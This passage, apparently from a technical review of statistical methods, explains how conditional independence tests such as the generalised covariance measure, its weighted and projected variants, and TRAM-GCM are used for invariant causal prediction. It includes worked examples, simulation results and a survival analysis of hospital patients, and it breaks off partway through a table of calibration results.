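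He and colleagues also repeated a published analysis of face photographs to test whether a region such as the eyes provides information about a person's age beyond the rest of the picture. A neural network pretrained on a large, general image collection gave p-values above 5 percent, which suggests that no single region is essential. When they trained the same network from scratch, its age estimates became less accurate and the p-values fell for every region. The conclusion is hard to trust because it changes with the network's starting weights. The experiment cannot give an error rate, since nobody knows the right answer for these photographs.

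Some errors come from the test's design and are avoidable. The original kernel test combines Y and X_S in one set of features, so its regression has to relearn X_S, which is already known, and the penalty biases the result. Bergen and colleagues describe a later version that predicts only the features of Y and then multiplies them by the known features of X_S. This removes a major source of false rejections, although the multiplication can magnify any remaining regression error. He and colleagues also found a gap in the original argument that the test keeps its large-sample distribution when ridge regression with a fixed penalty estimates the means. The test's inventors agreed that the gap exists.

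*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) tests conditional independence in data that arrive over time. Such a test starts with a stake of 1 and bets on dependence at each step. If the variables are conditionally independent, the bets are fair, and the stake reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5 percent. Regression errors can tilt the bets in favour of dependence, so the stake may grow even under independence. The paper shows that the excess of false rejections over a finite period is limited if the estimated means are accurate enough. In its benchmarks, the test tended to control false rejections much better than earlier methods, with similar power. However, the known rates at which these estimates improve can be slow, so the theoretical guarantee is weak for small samples.

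### What a wrong decision does to the reported causes

Consider again the model in which X₁ is the only parent of Y, and X₂ is an effect of both. Almost any regression can fit the straight line for the invariant set {X₁, X₂}, but {X₁} alone requires a curve. Suppose a flexible regression fits this curve well, but leaves a difference of Δ = 0.05σ between two equally large environments. With 2,000 data points, the test then rejects {X₁} in 20 percent of samples. It accepts {X₁, X₂} in about 95 percent, and almost always rejects the empty set and {X₂}. In 15 to 20 percent of samples, {X₁, X₂} is therefore the only accepted set, and the procedure wrongly reports X₂ as a cause. With 10,000 data points, this happens in 66 to 71 percent of samples, although the coverage guarantee allows at most 5 percent.

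A stricter significance level helps only until the sample gets large. At a level of 1 percent, the test falsely rejects {X₁} in 7 percent of samples with 2,000 data points, but in 47 percent with 10,000. A stricter level also makes the test accept more sets that are not invariant.

Accepting such sets shortens the list of reported causes. With five predictors, 16 candidate sets leave out any given parent, and wrongly accepting even one of them removes that parent from the list. An overfitted regression, a small held-out sample or a cautious threshold makes this error more likely.

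Both errors occur when targets have many parents. In the 2018 simulations, the tests often accepted a subset of the parents. Bias can also lead a test to reject the full parent set, which is harder to fit because it contains more variables.

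## Does predicting the environment as well protect against regression error?

Comparing residuals can give the wrong result when the regression for Y is biased by different amounts in different environments. The generalised covariance measure (GCM), a test by Shah and Peters, mostly avoids this problem by also predicting the environment from X_S. An error in the regression for Y then biases the result only where the prediction of the environment is also wrong.

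### How the test works

Label two environments 0 and 1. For a candidate set S, the test has four steps:

1. Regress Y on X_S and calculate the residuals.
2. Regress E on X_S and calculate the residuals. The prediction is now the probability of environment 1, and the residual is the residualised environment.
3. Multiply the two residuals of each data point to get R₁, …, R_n.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error:

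T = √n · R̄ / s_R,

where R̄ is the mean of the products and s_R is their standard deviation. If S is invariant and the regressions are good enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The test rejects at the 5 percent level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In the invented data set of 16 patients, hospital B has one sixth of the patients on 5 milligrams, half of those on 10 and five sixths of those on 20. The patient at hospital B on 5 milligrams had a drop of 5.8 points, compared with a mean of 4 at that dose. The residual is 1.8 for the drop and 5/6 for the hospital, and their product is 1.5. For the set {dose}, the 16 products have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so T is 1.1 and the p-value is 0.26. For the empty set, T is 3.0 and the p-value is 0.002. The procedure therefore reports the dose as a cause, as it did with the Wilcoxon and Levene tests,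 although 16 patients are too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

The GCM test divides by the standard deviation of the products, whereas an ordinary correlation divides by the product of the two standard deviations. This matters when the noise is not additive. Suppose E = X·M and Y = X·N, with X, M and N standard normal. Then EY has variance 3, but the variances of E and Y multiply to 1. An ordinary correlation test at the 5 percent level would therefore reject the invariant set {X} about 26 percent of the time, while the GCM test keeps its level in large samples.

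### Why the two errors multiply

Write ε = Y − m(X_S) and ξ = E − p(X_S) for the residuals from perfect regressions, and δ_Y and δ_E for the errors of the fitted ones. The actual residuals are then ε + δ_Y and ξ + δ_E. Multiplying them gives four terms:

√n · R̄ = (1/√n) Σ εᵢξᵢ + (1/√n) Σ ξᵢδ_Y(Xᵢ) + (1/√n) Σ εᵢδ_E(Xᵢ) + (1/√n) Σ δ_Y(Xᵢ)δ_E(Xᵢ).

The first term contains only noise and produces the normal distribution. The next two average zero if S is invariant, because ξ and ε are as likely to push the sum up as down, and they shrink as the regressions improve. Only the last term is a systematic bias. If A_Y and A_E are the mean squared errors of the two regressions, this bias is at most

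√(n · A_Y · A_E).

It disappears in large samples if the product A_Y · A_E shrinks faster than 1/n. This holds, for example, if both errors shrink slightly faster than 1/√n.

A test that regresses only Y multiplies its residuals by E itself. Its bias can be as large as √(n · A_Y), which shrinks only if A_Y alone shrinks faster than 1/n. Flexible regressions do not learn that fast. Suppose both mean squared errors equal n^(−0.6), with all constants set to 1. The largest possible biases are then:

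| Data points | Y and E regressed | Only Y regressed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 16 |

If the noise products have a standard deviation of 1, a bias of 0.4 raises the false rejection rate from 5 to about 7 percent. A bias of 6.3 makes a false rejection almost certain. These are worst cases, which occur only when the two errors are proportional to each other across the values of X_S.

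The hospital example from the last section shows the effect of a partly wrong model for E. Suppose 5,000 patients receive a low dose and 5,000 a high one. Hospital B treats 25 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second. The drop in blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points at each dose. The fitted curve is half a point too low for the low dose and half a point too high for the high dose, so the mean residuals of the hospitals again differ by half a point. The false rejection rate depends on how well the second regression predicts the hospital:

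| Predicted share of hospital B, low and high dose | False rejections |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (dose ignored) | 71% |
| 40% and 60% | 37% |
| 30% and 70% | 9% |
| 25% and 75% (correct) | 5% |

The first row is the same as comparing mean residuals. The last row is easy to reach here because, with 5,000 patients per dose, the shares have a standard error of only 0.6 percentage points.

### The conditions for a valid test

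Shah and Peters prove that T approaches a standard normal distribution for an invariant set under these conditions:

- The product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n.
- The average of δ_Y², weighted by the variance of ξ at each data point, goes to zero. So does the average of δ_E², weighted by the variance of ε.
- The noise product εξ has a variance that is finite and greater than zero.

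The test has uniform level over a class of distributions if, throughout the class, the errors shrink this fast, the variance of εξ stays above a fixed positive number, and a moment of εξ slightly higher than the second stays bounded. If X_S nearly determines the environment, ξ has almost no variance, which helps explain why the GCM rejected the true parents almost every time in Patel's simulations.

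*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, a 2026 survey, requires only that the regressions be consistent, meaning that their errors eventually vanish. This requirement is too weak, because mean squared errors of n^(−0.4) vanish but still allow a bias of n^(0.1), which grows with the sample size and is 2.5 at 10,000 data points.

For a single predictor with bounded values, the condition holds if the two regression functions have limited slope. It gets harder to meet with more predictors. If both functions have two derivatives and no simpler structure, the usual rates satisfy it for up to three predictors. One error can shrink more slowly if the other shrinks faster. If A_E shrinks like n^(−0.8), then A_Y only has to shrink faster than n^(−0.2). Shah and Peters note that at least one of the functions needs about half as many derivatives as there are predictors,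 or five derivatives for ten predictors. The requirements are weaker for additive or sparse linear relations.

The researcher can fit the regressions to the same data used for the test, and the proof still holds. If S is invariant, ξ has mean zero conditional on all the values of Y and X_S, and δ_Y depends only on those values. The second term of the decomposition therefore still has mean zero, and the same argument applies to the third. The regressions only have to be accurate at the observed data points, which is why Shah and Peters prefer in-sample fits. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a sine wave in one of seven predictors, where an additive model sometimes had appreciably larger errors on new data.

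If S is not invariant, Y also carries information about ξ and the argument no longer holds, so the proof of power needs separate training data.

A second regression lowers the accuracy that the test needs, but in simulations the test can still reject too often. Scheidegger and colleagues found false rejection rates of around 5 percent with 400 data points and ten predictors, two of which had additive effects. When the effects were not additive, a GCM with additive regressions rejected too often. Shah and Peters used boosted regression trees and made both tested variables follow the same wave, exp(−x²/2)·sin(ax). At each sample size they tried (100, 1,000 and 10,000), they found a frequency a that made the test reject true independence too often. In simulations by Bergen and colleagues with seven predictors that had complicated effects, the GCM with automatically tuned random forests was also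 among the tests that falsely rejected too often.

### Several environments

With three or more environments, the researcher can make a 0/1 variable for each, such as "hospital A or not", and calculate T for each variable. The test statistic is the largest absolute value of these T values. Shah and Peters compare it with the largest absolute value of simulated normal variables that have the same correlations as the residual products.

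This gives a slightly lower threshold than a Bonferroni correction. For three environments that are equally common at every value of X_S, the threshold at the 5 percent level is 2.34 instead of 2.39. Summing the squares of all the T values would also add up their biases, while the bias of the maximum is no larger than the largest single bias. The maximum is also good at detecting one hospital that differs from many that agree.

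If E is a single continuous variable, such as temperature, one regression for E is enough and the test stays as it was.

### Differences that cancel

The GCM pays for its simplicity with a blind spot. As the example with slopes 2 and −1 showed, differences of opposite sign can cancel in the average covariance. The same happens in the simpler model

Y = E·X + noise,

where E is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of X, and X is symmetric around zero. The covariance at X = x is x, which averages zero, so the GCM rejects {X} in about 5 percent of samples, however large they are.

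Exact cancellation is rare in practice, but the GCM can have poor power even without it. If X has mean 0.1 instead of zero, and X and the noise both have variance 1, the GCM has only about 61 percent power with 1,000 data points, which is low for such a large change.

### Weighting the products

The weights of the weighted GCM can undo this cancellation. If the weight is the sign of X and X is standard normal, the average product in the example is 0.8, and T would be around 7 with only 100 data points.

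Researchers usually don't know where the covariance changes sign, so Scheidegger and colleagues suggest two methods. One estimates the weight from part of the data, 30 percent in their simulations. It fits both regressions to this part, multiplies their residuals, regresses the products on X_S, and uses the sign of the prediction as the weight. It then computes T from the remaining data. The data must be split because a weight chosen on the same data could copy the sign of each product and make every term positive.

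The other method avoids the split by trying several fixed weights. One weight is always 1, which gives the ordinary GCM. Each of the others switches from −1 to 1 at one of seven cut points for a single predictor, which makes 8 weights for one predictor and 71 for ten. The largest absolute T is again the test statistic. With one predictor, enough cut points will reveal any covariance that is not zero everywhere, but with two predictors they can miss one. In the model Y = E·X₁·X₂ + noise, with independent, symmetric predictors, the covariance is x₁·x₂. It averages to zero under every weight that depends on only one predictor, though an estimated weight can detect it.

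Both methods lose power when the ordinary GCM already works well, because one uses fewer data points and the other needs a higher threshold. Scheidegger and colleagues show this with 200 data points and a dependence that changes gradually from a straight line to a parabola. The GCM had the most power when the dependence was close to a straight line, but its power fell quickly as the curve bent, while both weighted versions kept considerable power.

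They also tested which predictors matter in three real data sets, given all the others:

| Data | GCM | Estimated weight | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Boston, 13 predictors | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Shares of online news articles, 58 predictors | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Power of simulated wave farms, 32 predictors | 0 | 11 | 32 |

The numbers are counts of predictors that are significant after a correction for multiple testing. Nobody knows the right answer for the first two data sets, but the wave farms are more informative. Their predictors are the coordinates of 16 identical converters, so by symmetry either all or none of them should matter. A converter's position very likely affects the power output, so the GCM probably missed 32 real effects.

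### Learning which difference to test

If E is continuous, even a weighted GCM can miss a change in the mean. Suppose E is standard normal and independent of X, and Y = E² + noise. E predicts Y, but the covariance between E² and E is zero at every value of X, so no weight on X lets the test detect the dependence.

The projected covariance measure (PCM) by Lundborg and colleagues replaces E with a function f(X_S, E) that it learns from the data. It tests whether E helps to predict the mean of Y once X_S is known. This is the case exactly when some function f has a nonzero average covariance with Y given X_S. The function that gives the most power is

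f(x, e) = (mean of Y given x and e − mean of Y given x) / (variance of Y given x and e).

The test proceeds as follows:

1. Split the data into two halves.
2. On one half, predict Y from X_S and E. Subtract the part of this prediction that X_S alone explains.
3. On the same half, estimate the variance of Y given X_S and E, and divide by it. This gives the estimate of f.
4. On the other half, regress both Y and the estimated f on X_S, multiply the residuals and calculate T as in the GCM.
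5. Reject at the 5 percent level if T is above 1.645.

The last step is one-sided because the learned function should make T positive if there is a violation. In the example Y = E² + noise, the test would learn a function close to E² − 1.

For two environments labelled 0 and 1, the numerator of f simplifies to

(E − p(x)) · (m₁(x) − m₀(x)).

This is the residualised environment multiplied by the difference in means, so the PCM becomes a weighted GCM. The weight depends on the size of the difference as well as its sign. In the model Y = b·E·X + noise, with small b and standard normal X, a test with weight sign(X) needs 1.57 times as many data points as one with weight X.

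When S is invariant, the true f is zero everywhere and the learned f contains only estimation error, so the numerator and denominator of T both approach zero. Lundborg and colleagues prove that T still approaches a normal distribution under suitable conditions on the regressions. The reason is simple in a linear model, where the learned f is a small coefficient times the environment. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the coefficient's size and leaves only its sign, which cannot favour positive values of T because it comes from the other half of the data.

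The PCM's main drawback is that it splits the data. Suppose Y is higher by the same amount at every value of X_S in one environment, and the GCM detects this with 80 percent power. A PCM that has learned f perfectly has about 63 percent power, because it calculates T from half the data. Different splits can also give different decisions, so Lundborg and colleagues average T over many splits and usually keep the threshold of 1.645. A strict guarantee would require 2.06, but they found that this makes the test very conservative. Each split takes five regressions, compared with two for the GCM. With seven predictors and ten splits, testing all 128 candidate sets takes 6,400 regressions with the PCM and 256 with the GCM.

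The PCM can still be more powerful than a comparison of prediction errors with and without E. If two environments differ in their mean by d, adding E reduces the mean squared error by an amount proportional to d². Methods that estimate the two errors on separate parts of the data need d to be at least of order n^(−1/4), whereas the PCM can detect differences of order n^(−1/2) in a linear model. With 10,000 data points and constants set to 1, those methods need a difference of 0.1, and the PCM can detect one of 0.01.

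### Changes in variance and newer tests

Like the GCM and its weighted version, the PCM cannot detect a change in variance alone, because f is zero whenever the mean of Y is stable.

Shah and Peters suggest also applying the GCM to several transformations of Y, chosen before looking at the data. In the earlier example Y = X² + E·noise, using Y² would reveal the noisier environment. But the regression must then estimate the mean of Y², which contains x⁴ and is harder to estimate than x². Each added transformation also raises the threshold.

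Kernel tests use many transformations at once. *A general framework for the analysis of kernel-based tests* (2022) builds on the weighted test to give an early kernel version of the GCM. Later work showed that the GCM and the kernel conditional independence test belong to the same family. With linear kernels on Y and E, the kernel test measures the same weighted covariance as the weighted GCM.

Bergen and colleagues' generalised kernel covariance measure has the same error structure as the GCM. It predicts the kernel features of both variables, and the product of the two mean squared errors again has to shrink faster than 1/n. One of the two nonlinear settings where it did so well was a change in variance alone, but its power was below average for a small linear effect. It misses the slopes of 1 and −1, which the spectral test by Miyazaki and Uematsu can detect.

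| Test | Higher mean everywhere | Slopes 1 and −1 | Only the variance changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCM | detects | misses | misses |
| Weighted GCM, estimated weight | detects | detects | misses |
| PCM | detects | detects | misses |
| Generalised kernel covariance measure | detects | misses | detects |
| Spectral test | detects | detects | detects |

The table is for large samples and accurate regressions. In a small sample, the GCM may well be the best choice for a simple shift in the mean, as Scheidegger and colleagues also conclude. False causes can be added only if the true parents are rejected, so a test that does not need very accurate regressions is attractive even if it cannot detect some violations of invariance.

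Researchers already use the GCM for invariant causal prediction. Kook and colleagues adapted it to outcomes such as categories and survival times, and used a random forest to predict the environment. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* includes it as one of four invariance tests for yes-or-no outcomes. To predict the outcome, the method in that paper keeps the sets of predictors with p-values above a cutoff and averages the predictions from the most accurate ones.

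The software is mostly in R. The package GeneralisedCovarianceMeasure contains the original test, weightedGCM contains the weighted ones, and comets contains both kinds and the PCM. None of the Python libraries in the 2026 survey includes the GCM, but a basic version needs only two regressions and a few lines of code.

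## How is invariance tested for yes-or-no, count and survival outcomes?

The GCM requires a residual of Y that averages zero at every value of X_S. For a continuous outcome, this can be the observed value minus a prediction, but in a survival study the observed value may be missing. Kook and colleagues instead derive a residual from the likelihood of a regression model, and this residual exists for categories, counts and survival times.

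These outcomes generally don't have additive noise. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on the probability of "yes", and the variance of a count usually grows with its mean. Survival times can also be censored. If a patient is still alive when the study ends, the researcher knows only that the survival time is longer than the follow-up.

### Transformation models

A transformation model describes the whole distribution of Y given the predictors:

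P(Y ≤ y | X = x) = F(h(y | x)).

The researcher chooses a fixed distribution function F, such as the normal or logistic. The function h increases with y and depends on x. Kook and colleagues restrict it to the form h(y | x) = h₀(y) − f(x), so the predictors shift the distribution of the transformed outcome without changing its shape. When f is a weighted sum of the predictors, β·x, this form includes many familiar models.

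| Outcome | Model | F | h₀(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | linear regression with normal noise | normal | straight line |
| Yes or no | logistic regression | logistic | a single threshold |
| Ordered categories | proportional odds | logistic | one threshold between each pair of neighbours |
| Count | count transformation model | logistic, for example | increasing step function |
| Survival time | Weibull | 1 − exp(−exp(z)) | a + b·log(y) |
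| Survival time | Cox | 1 − exp(−exp(z)) | increasing step function |

For logistic regression, F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the probability of "no" is F(θ − β·x), where θ is the threshold. One can generate such an outcome by drawing a noise value Z from F and recording "no" if Z is at most θ − β·x, and "yes" otherwise. The noise is still independent of the predictors, but it enters before the continuous value is turned into a category. The same mechanism can therefore operate in every environment even when the variance of the ordinary residuals differs between environments.

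### Score residuals

To get the score residual of a data point, add a small constant α to h and see how fast the log-likelihood of that data point changes:

R = ∂/∂α log-likelihood(h + α), at α = 0.

For logistic regression, the score residual is the predicted probability of "yes" minus y. This is the ordinary residual with its sign reversed, which doesn't affect the test. For linear regression with normal noise, the score residual is a rescaled ordinary residual.

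In the Cox model, the score residual is 1 − Λ for a patient who died and −Λ for a censored patient, where Λ is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of surviving up to the time of death or the end of follow-up. Suppose the model gives a patient a 50 percent chance of surviving two years, so that Λ is 0.69 at that point. The residual is 0.31 if the patient dies at exactly two years and −0.69 if follow-up ends then with the patient still alive. A patient who dies when the predicted chance of survival is still 90 percent has a residual of 0.89.

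If the model is correct, these residuals average zero at every x, because the true h maximises the expected log-likelihood and the derivative at a maximum is zero. For an invariant set S, this holds in every environment, so the residuals have zero covariance with the environment given X_S. With censored data, the time when follow-up ends must also be independent of survival time given the parents of Y.

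### The TRAM-GCM test

Kook and colleagues call their test TRAM-GCM, where TRAM is short for "transformation model". For a candidate set S, the test fits the transformation model of Y given X_S by maximum likelihood and calculates the score residuals. It then follows the same steps as the GCM, using, for instance, a random forest to predict E from X_S.

For a yes-or-no outcome, this test is the GCM with logistic regression as the model for Y. If E has several components, the test removes the correlations between their statistics and then sums the squares, whereas Shah and Peters use only the largest statistic in absolute value.

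An example with two predictors shows the test at work:

- E is 0 or 1 with equal probability
- X₁ = −E + N₁
- Y = 1 if 0.5·X₁ > N_Y, and 0 otherwise
- X₂ = Y + 0.8·E + N₂

N₁ and N₂ are standard normal and N_Y is standard logistic. The log-odds of Y = 1 given X₁ are 0.5·X₁ in both environments, so {X₁} is invariant. X₂ is an effect of Y. Given Y, it is normal around 0.8·E or 1 + 0.8·E, and comparing these two densities gives the log-odds for both predictors together:

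0.5·X₁ + X₂ − 0.5 − 0.8·E.

The pair predicts Y better than X₁ alone, but the log-odds differ by 0.8 between the environments. The next table compares the probability of Y = 1 for each candidate set at one choice of values.

| Candidate set | Values | E = 0 | E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | none | 50% | 38% |
| {X₁} | X₁ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| {X₂} | X₂ = 0.9 | 60% | 29% |
| {X₁, X₂} | X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0.9 | 60% | 40% |

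With enough data, the test accepts only {X₁}, and the procedure correctly reports X₁. With the 500 observations that Kook and colleagues use, the test detects the difference between 50 and 38 percent in only about 75 percent of samples. In the rest, the empty set passes, so the procedure reports no variables.

The test has uniform asymptotic level under much the same conditions as the GCM, including that the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This condition is much easier to meet with a correct model that has a fixed number of coefficients, because the mean squared error of its score residuals is typically proportional to 1/n. The prediction of the environment then only has to be consistent, however slowly it converges. The guarantee covers only distributions in which the chosen model holds, but to control the risk of reporting a false cause, the model only has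 to be correct for Y given its parents, not for the other candidate sets.

### Why a good fit in one environment is not enough

The model will often be wrong for the other sets of predictors. Suppose the log-odds of Y are X₁ + X₂, where X₂ is −2 or 2 with equal probability and independent of X₁. If we leave out X₂, the probability of "yes" is 50 percent at X₁ = 0, 74 percent at X₁ = 2 and 94 percent at X₁ = 4. The corresponding log-odds are 0, 1.05 and 2.74, which do not lie on a straight line, so a logistic regression on X₁ alone is wrong. It might therefore be possible to find the parents from a single environment by checking which set of predictors the model fits.

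Kook and colleagues prove that this cannot work in general. They start with a model in which X₁ causes Y and construct X₂ as an effect of Y, in such a way that Y depends on X₂ exactly as it depends on X₁. The joint distribution is

f(x₁) · f(y | x₁) · f(y | x₂) · f(x₂) / f(y),

which stays the same if x₁ and x₂ trade places. The data could equally well come from X₁ → Y → X₂ or from X₂ → Y → X₁, and the transformation model for Y given its parent is correct in both cases. No amount of data from this distribution can tell which predictor is the cause.

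In their numerical example, all three variables have three ordered categories. Y falls in its highest category with probability 40, 48 or 55 percent, depending on the value of either predictor. They drew 100 samples of 10,000 data points each and tested the fit of both proportional odds models at the 5 percent level. The test rejected the model with X₁ four times and the model with X₂ five times, close to the five rejections expected for a correct model.

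Polinelli, Vinciotti and Wit (2024), in *Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance*, are more optimistic and argue that data from one environment are enough to identify the causal model in logistic and Poisson regression. They divide each squared residual by the variance that the model predicts and call the average the Pearson risk. In these regressions, the Pearson risk is 1 when the predictors are the true parents. They argue that, apart from exceptional distributions and irrelevant extra predictors, only the causal model both has a value of 1 and maximizes the likelihood.

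Some exceptions are simple, though. In the environment E = 0 of the two-predictor example, the log-odds given X₁ and X₂ are 0.5·X₁ + X₂ − 0.5. A logistic regression on both predictors is therefore correctly specified, and its Pearson risk is 1, the same as for X₁ alone. If the regression function can take any shape, every candidate set has a Pearson risk of 1 for a yes-or-no outcome, because the probability of "yes" determines the variance. The criterion is more informative for counts, because a count that is Poisson given its causes is usually not Poisson given its effects.

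### The Wald test and missed curves

For models with a linear f, Kook and colleagues also offer a simpler test, TRAM-Wald. It adds the environment and its products with each predictor in S to the model, then tests whether all the added coefficients are zero. If the larger model is correct, these coefficients are zero exactly when S is invariant. The test checks directly for changes in slope, so it can detect some differences that cancel in the GCM.

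The Wald test becomes unreliable when the true effect is not linear. In one simulation, a continuous outcome depends on X₁ through 0.5·x + sin(πx)·exp(−x²/2), and the environment shifts the mean of X₁ from 0 to 1. The best straight line then has a slope of 0.59 in one environment and 0.48 in the other, although the mechanism is the same. The Wald test treats this difference as a violation of invariance, so over 300 samples of 300 data points, it rejected the invariant set {X₁} too often. The p-values of TRAM-GCM stayed close to the uniform distribution that a valid test should produce, because TRAM-GCM also predicts the environment from X₁, which removes most of the effect of the nonlinearity that the straight line misses.

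In a second simulation, the effect was linear, but there were many irrelevant predictors and the model was fitted with a penalty that shrank the coefficients towards zero. The Wald test again rejected too often. So did a plain correlation test between the score residuals and the environment E, which shows that score residuals alone are not enough. TRAM-GCM, which also residualises E, showed no sign of excess rejections.

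### Simulations with correct models

The main simulations give the model-based tests an advantage, because the model for Y given its parents was always correct. The simulations covered eight types of model, including logistic, count, Weibull and Cox regression. For each type, Kook and colleagues drew 100 random causal graphs with up to three ancestors and two descendants of Y, and 20 data sets per graph. The environment was a 0/1 variable that shifted the means of predictors, and sample sizes started at 100.

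All methods reported false causes in at most about 5 percent of data sets, and all found more parents as the samples grew. The Wald test had the most power. TRAM-GCM did about as well as an ordinary GCM with random forests for both regressions, and slightly better for counts. Knowing the right model thus helped the Wald test more than it helped the GCM. For yes-or-no outcomes, TRAM-GCM did about as well as a test that fits logistic models with and without E and compares how well they rank the cases.

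Results were worse in a variant with a hidden parent. The environment affected this parent, so no set of measured predictors was invariant and the procedure should have selected no variables. But in small samples the tests often lacked the power to reject every set, and the procedure then selected variables that were not parents more often than the significance level allows. This error became less common with more data.

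### Survival of critically ill patients

The largest application uses the American SUPPORT2 data on 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients. During follow-up of up to five and a half years, 68.1 percent of them died, and the survival times of the rest are censored. Kook and colleagues left out 43 patients with missing values and fitted Cox models with eight predictors, which give 256 candidate sets. They used the number of other illnesses a patient had as the environment.

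The full set of eight predictors was not invariant, since adding the number of illnesses to the model gave a p-value below 0.0001. Some smaller sets passed, and all of them included age and cancer status. The table's p-value for each predictor is the largest p-value of any set that leaves that predictor out.

| Predictor | TRAM-GCM | TRAM-Wald |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
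| Age | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Diabetes | 0.157 | 0.080 |
| Sex | 0.162 | 0.089 |
| Dementia | 0.176 | 0.077 |
| Race | 0.220 | 0.127 |
| Coma score | 0.239 | 0.127 |
| Disease group | 0.239 | 0.127 |

Both tests therefore select cancer and age as causes of survival time. This result is plausible but unsurprising, and the choice of environment is open to doubt. If an unrecorded illness shortens life, it affects both the number of illnesses and survival, so no set of the measured predictors is invariant. Kook and colleagues point out that the method should then return no causes. This safeguard requires enough power to reject every set, and small samples lacked that power in the simulations with a hidden parent.

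The results also depend on the choice of environment variables. With race as a second environment variable, TRAM-GCM adds diabetes to the list, and the Wald test adds diabetes, dementia and sex.

Kook and colleagues also checked the effect of censoring. They took a random share of the patients who had died and treated them as censored at the time of death, which makes the end of follow-up informative about survival. They did this ten times for each share. With 10 percent of deaths altered, the Wald test returned both age and cancer in all ten runs. With 30 percent it did so in four runs, and with 90 percent in only one, where most runs returned no variables.

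The method usually finds fewer causes than the two in this study. Kook and colleagues applied it to roughly ten real data sets, and the test often rejected every candidate set or accepted every one. In both cases, the method identifies no causes.

### Survival forests and later work

When no standard model seems suitable, a survival forest can be used instead. This random forest for censored times estimates the distribution function of Y at each x. Applying the inverse of F to this estimate gives h, and the score residuals follow as before. In 300 simulated data sets of 80 patients, with all survival times cut off at a fixed limit, this version found more of the true parents than a Cox model or an ordinary GCM that ignored the censoring. The ordinary GCM also reported too many false causes, but the Cox model did not, even though its assumptions did not hold for these data. The uniform level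 theorem does not cover the forest version.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* uses invariance tests for yes-or-no outcomes to choose predictors rather than to identify causes. In its light-tunnel experiment, only one of the 128 subsets of predictors passed both the invariance test and a check of predictive accuracy. That subset contained the lamp's three colour settings and two sensor readings, and left out the two readings manipulated across the environments. The two sensor readings it kept do not cause the target, but they improved the predictions, probably because background light affects all the sensors.

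The R package *tramicp* (Kook, 2025) contains both tests, with ready-made functions for the models in the first table. A researcher who already knows some of the parents can make them mandatory, and each one halves the number of candidate sets. In the hospital study, fixing age, dementia and diabetes left 32 sets to test, and both tests still identified cancer as a parent. However, the results may be misleading if a mandatory variable is not a parent.

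## What happens when the environments hardly overlap?

Invariant causal prediction needs environments with different predictor values. If every hospital prescribed the same doses to similar patients, blood pressure would have the same distribution everywhere, and even the empty set would pass the invariance test. But a test can compare two hospitals only at doses that both prescribe. The interventions that make environments informative also reduce their overlap, which is the extent to which they contain data at the same values of X_S.

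In the extreme case, hospital A gives all its patients 5 milligrams and hospital B gives all its patients 20. The dose then determines the hospital, so {dose} is invariant by definition, however the hospitals differ. As Patel notes, the distribution of Y in an environment can be anything at values where that environment has no data. A wrong set such as {visits} would also be invariant if the number of visits revealed the hospital. The two sets have no variable in common, so the procedure would report no causes even with a perfect test.

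Poor overlap between the environments reduces power but not coverage when the test is perfect. When the test relies on estimated regressions, poor overlap can also make it reject the true parents.

The environments overlap less as a candidate set grows. Suppose the predictors are independent and normal with variance 1, and each predictor's mean differs by two units between two environments. The best guess of which environment an observation came from is right 84 percent of the time with one predictor, 92 percent with two and 98 percent with four. The full parent set contains every parent that the environments shift, so it has less overlap than its subsets.

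### How a difference disappears from the residuals

The pooled regression averages the means of the environments, weighted by the probability of each environment at x:

m(x) = Σ_e P(e | x) · m_e(x).

With two environments labelled 0 and 1, and p(x) the probability of environment 1, the residuals in environment 1 average

m₁(x) − m(x) = (1 − p(x)) · (m₁(x) − m₀(x)).

At values of x where nearly all the data come from environment 1, p(x) is close to 1. The pooled curve then follows that environment's mean, and the difference between the environments almost vanishes from its residuals. The average product in the GCM contains the factor p(x) · (1 − p(x)), so it shrinks as well, but its noise also shrinks, so the GCM loses power more slowly.

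Suppose there are 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals, and half of all patients receive a low dose and half a high one. At either dose, blood pressure drops by 2 points more at hospital B, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so {dose} is not invariant. Hospital A treats most of the low-dose patients and hospital B most of the high-dose patients. With perfect regressions and tests at the 5 percent level, the results are these:

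| Share of the more common hospital at each dose | Difference in mean residuals | Power, comparing mean residuals | Power, GCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 99% | 99% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 92% | 97% |
| 90% | 0.72 | 36% | 75% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 5% | 14% |

In the last row, only about 20 patients received the dose that is unusual for their hospital. Nearly all the information about the difference comes from them, so no other test could do much better.

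### Why regression errors matter more

When X_S nearly determines the environment, the residualised environment is close to zero for most data points. The standard error of the average product is then small too, so the same regression errors change the result more.

Now suppose {dose} is invariant in the same study, but the regressions are imperfect. The fitted curve is one point too low at the low dose and one point too high at the high dose. The predicted share of hospital B is 5 percentage points too high at the low dose and 5 too low at the high dose. With these errors, the GCM falsely rejects {dose} about 7 percent of the time if both hospitals are equally common at each dose, and 52 percent of the time if 99 percent of the patients at each dose come from one hospital.

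The uniform guarantee by Shah and Peters requires the variance of the noise products to stay above a lower limit, which has much the same effect as a separate condition of good overlap would.

### The 2026 calibration study

Patel's comparison of five test designs shows how serious the problem can be. The simulated interventions shifted a predictor's mean up or down by two units and increased its noise. The table gives rejection rates in percent at a nominal level of 5 percent. False rejection rates are based on 150 data sets per mechanism, and power is based on 100.

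| Design | False rejections: linear | Increasing | Saturating | Power: parents missing | Power: effect of Y added to the parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with similar predictions | 49.3 | 50.0 | 24.0 | 98 | 81 |
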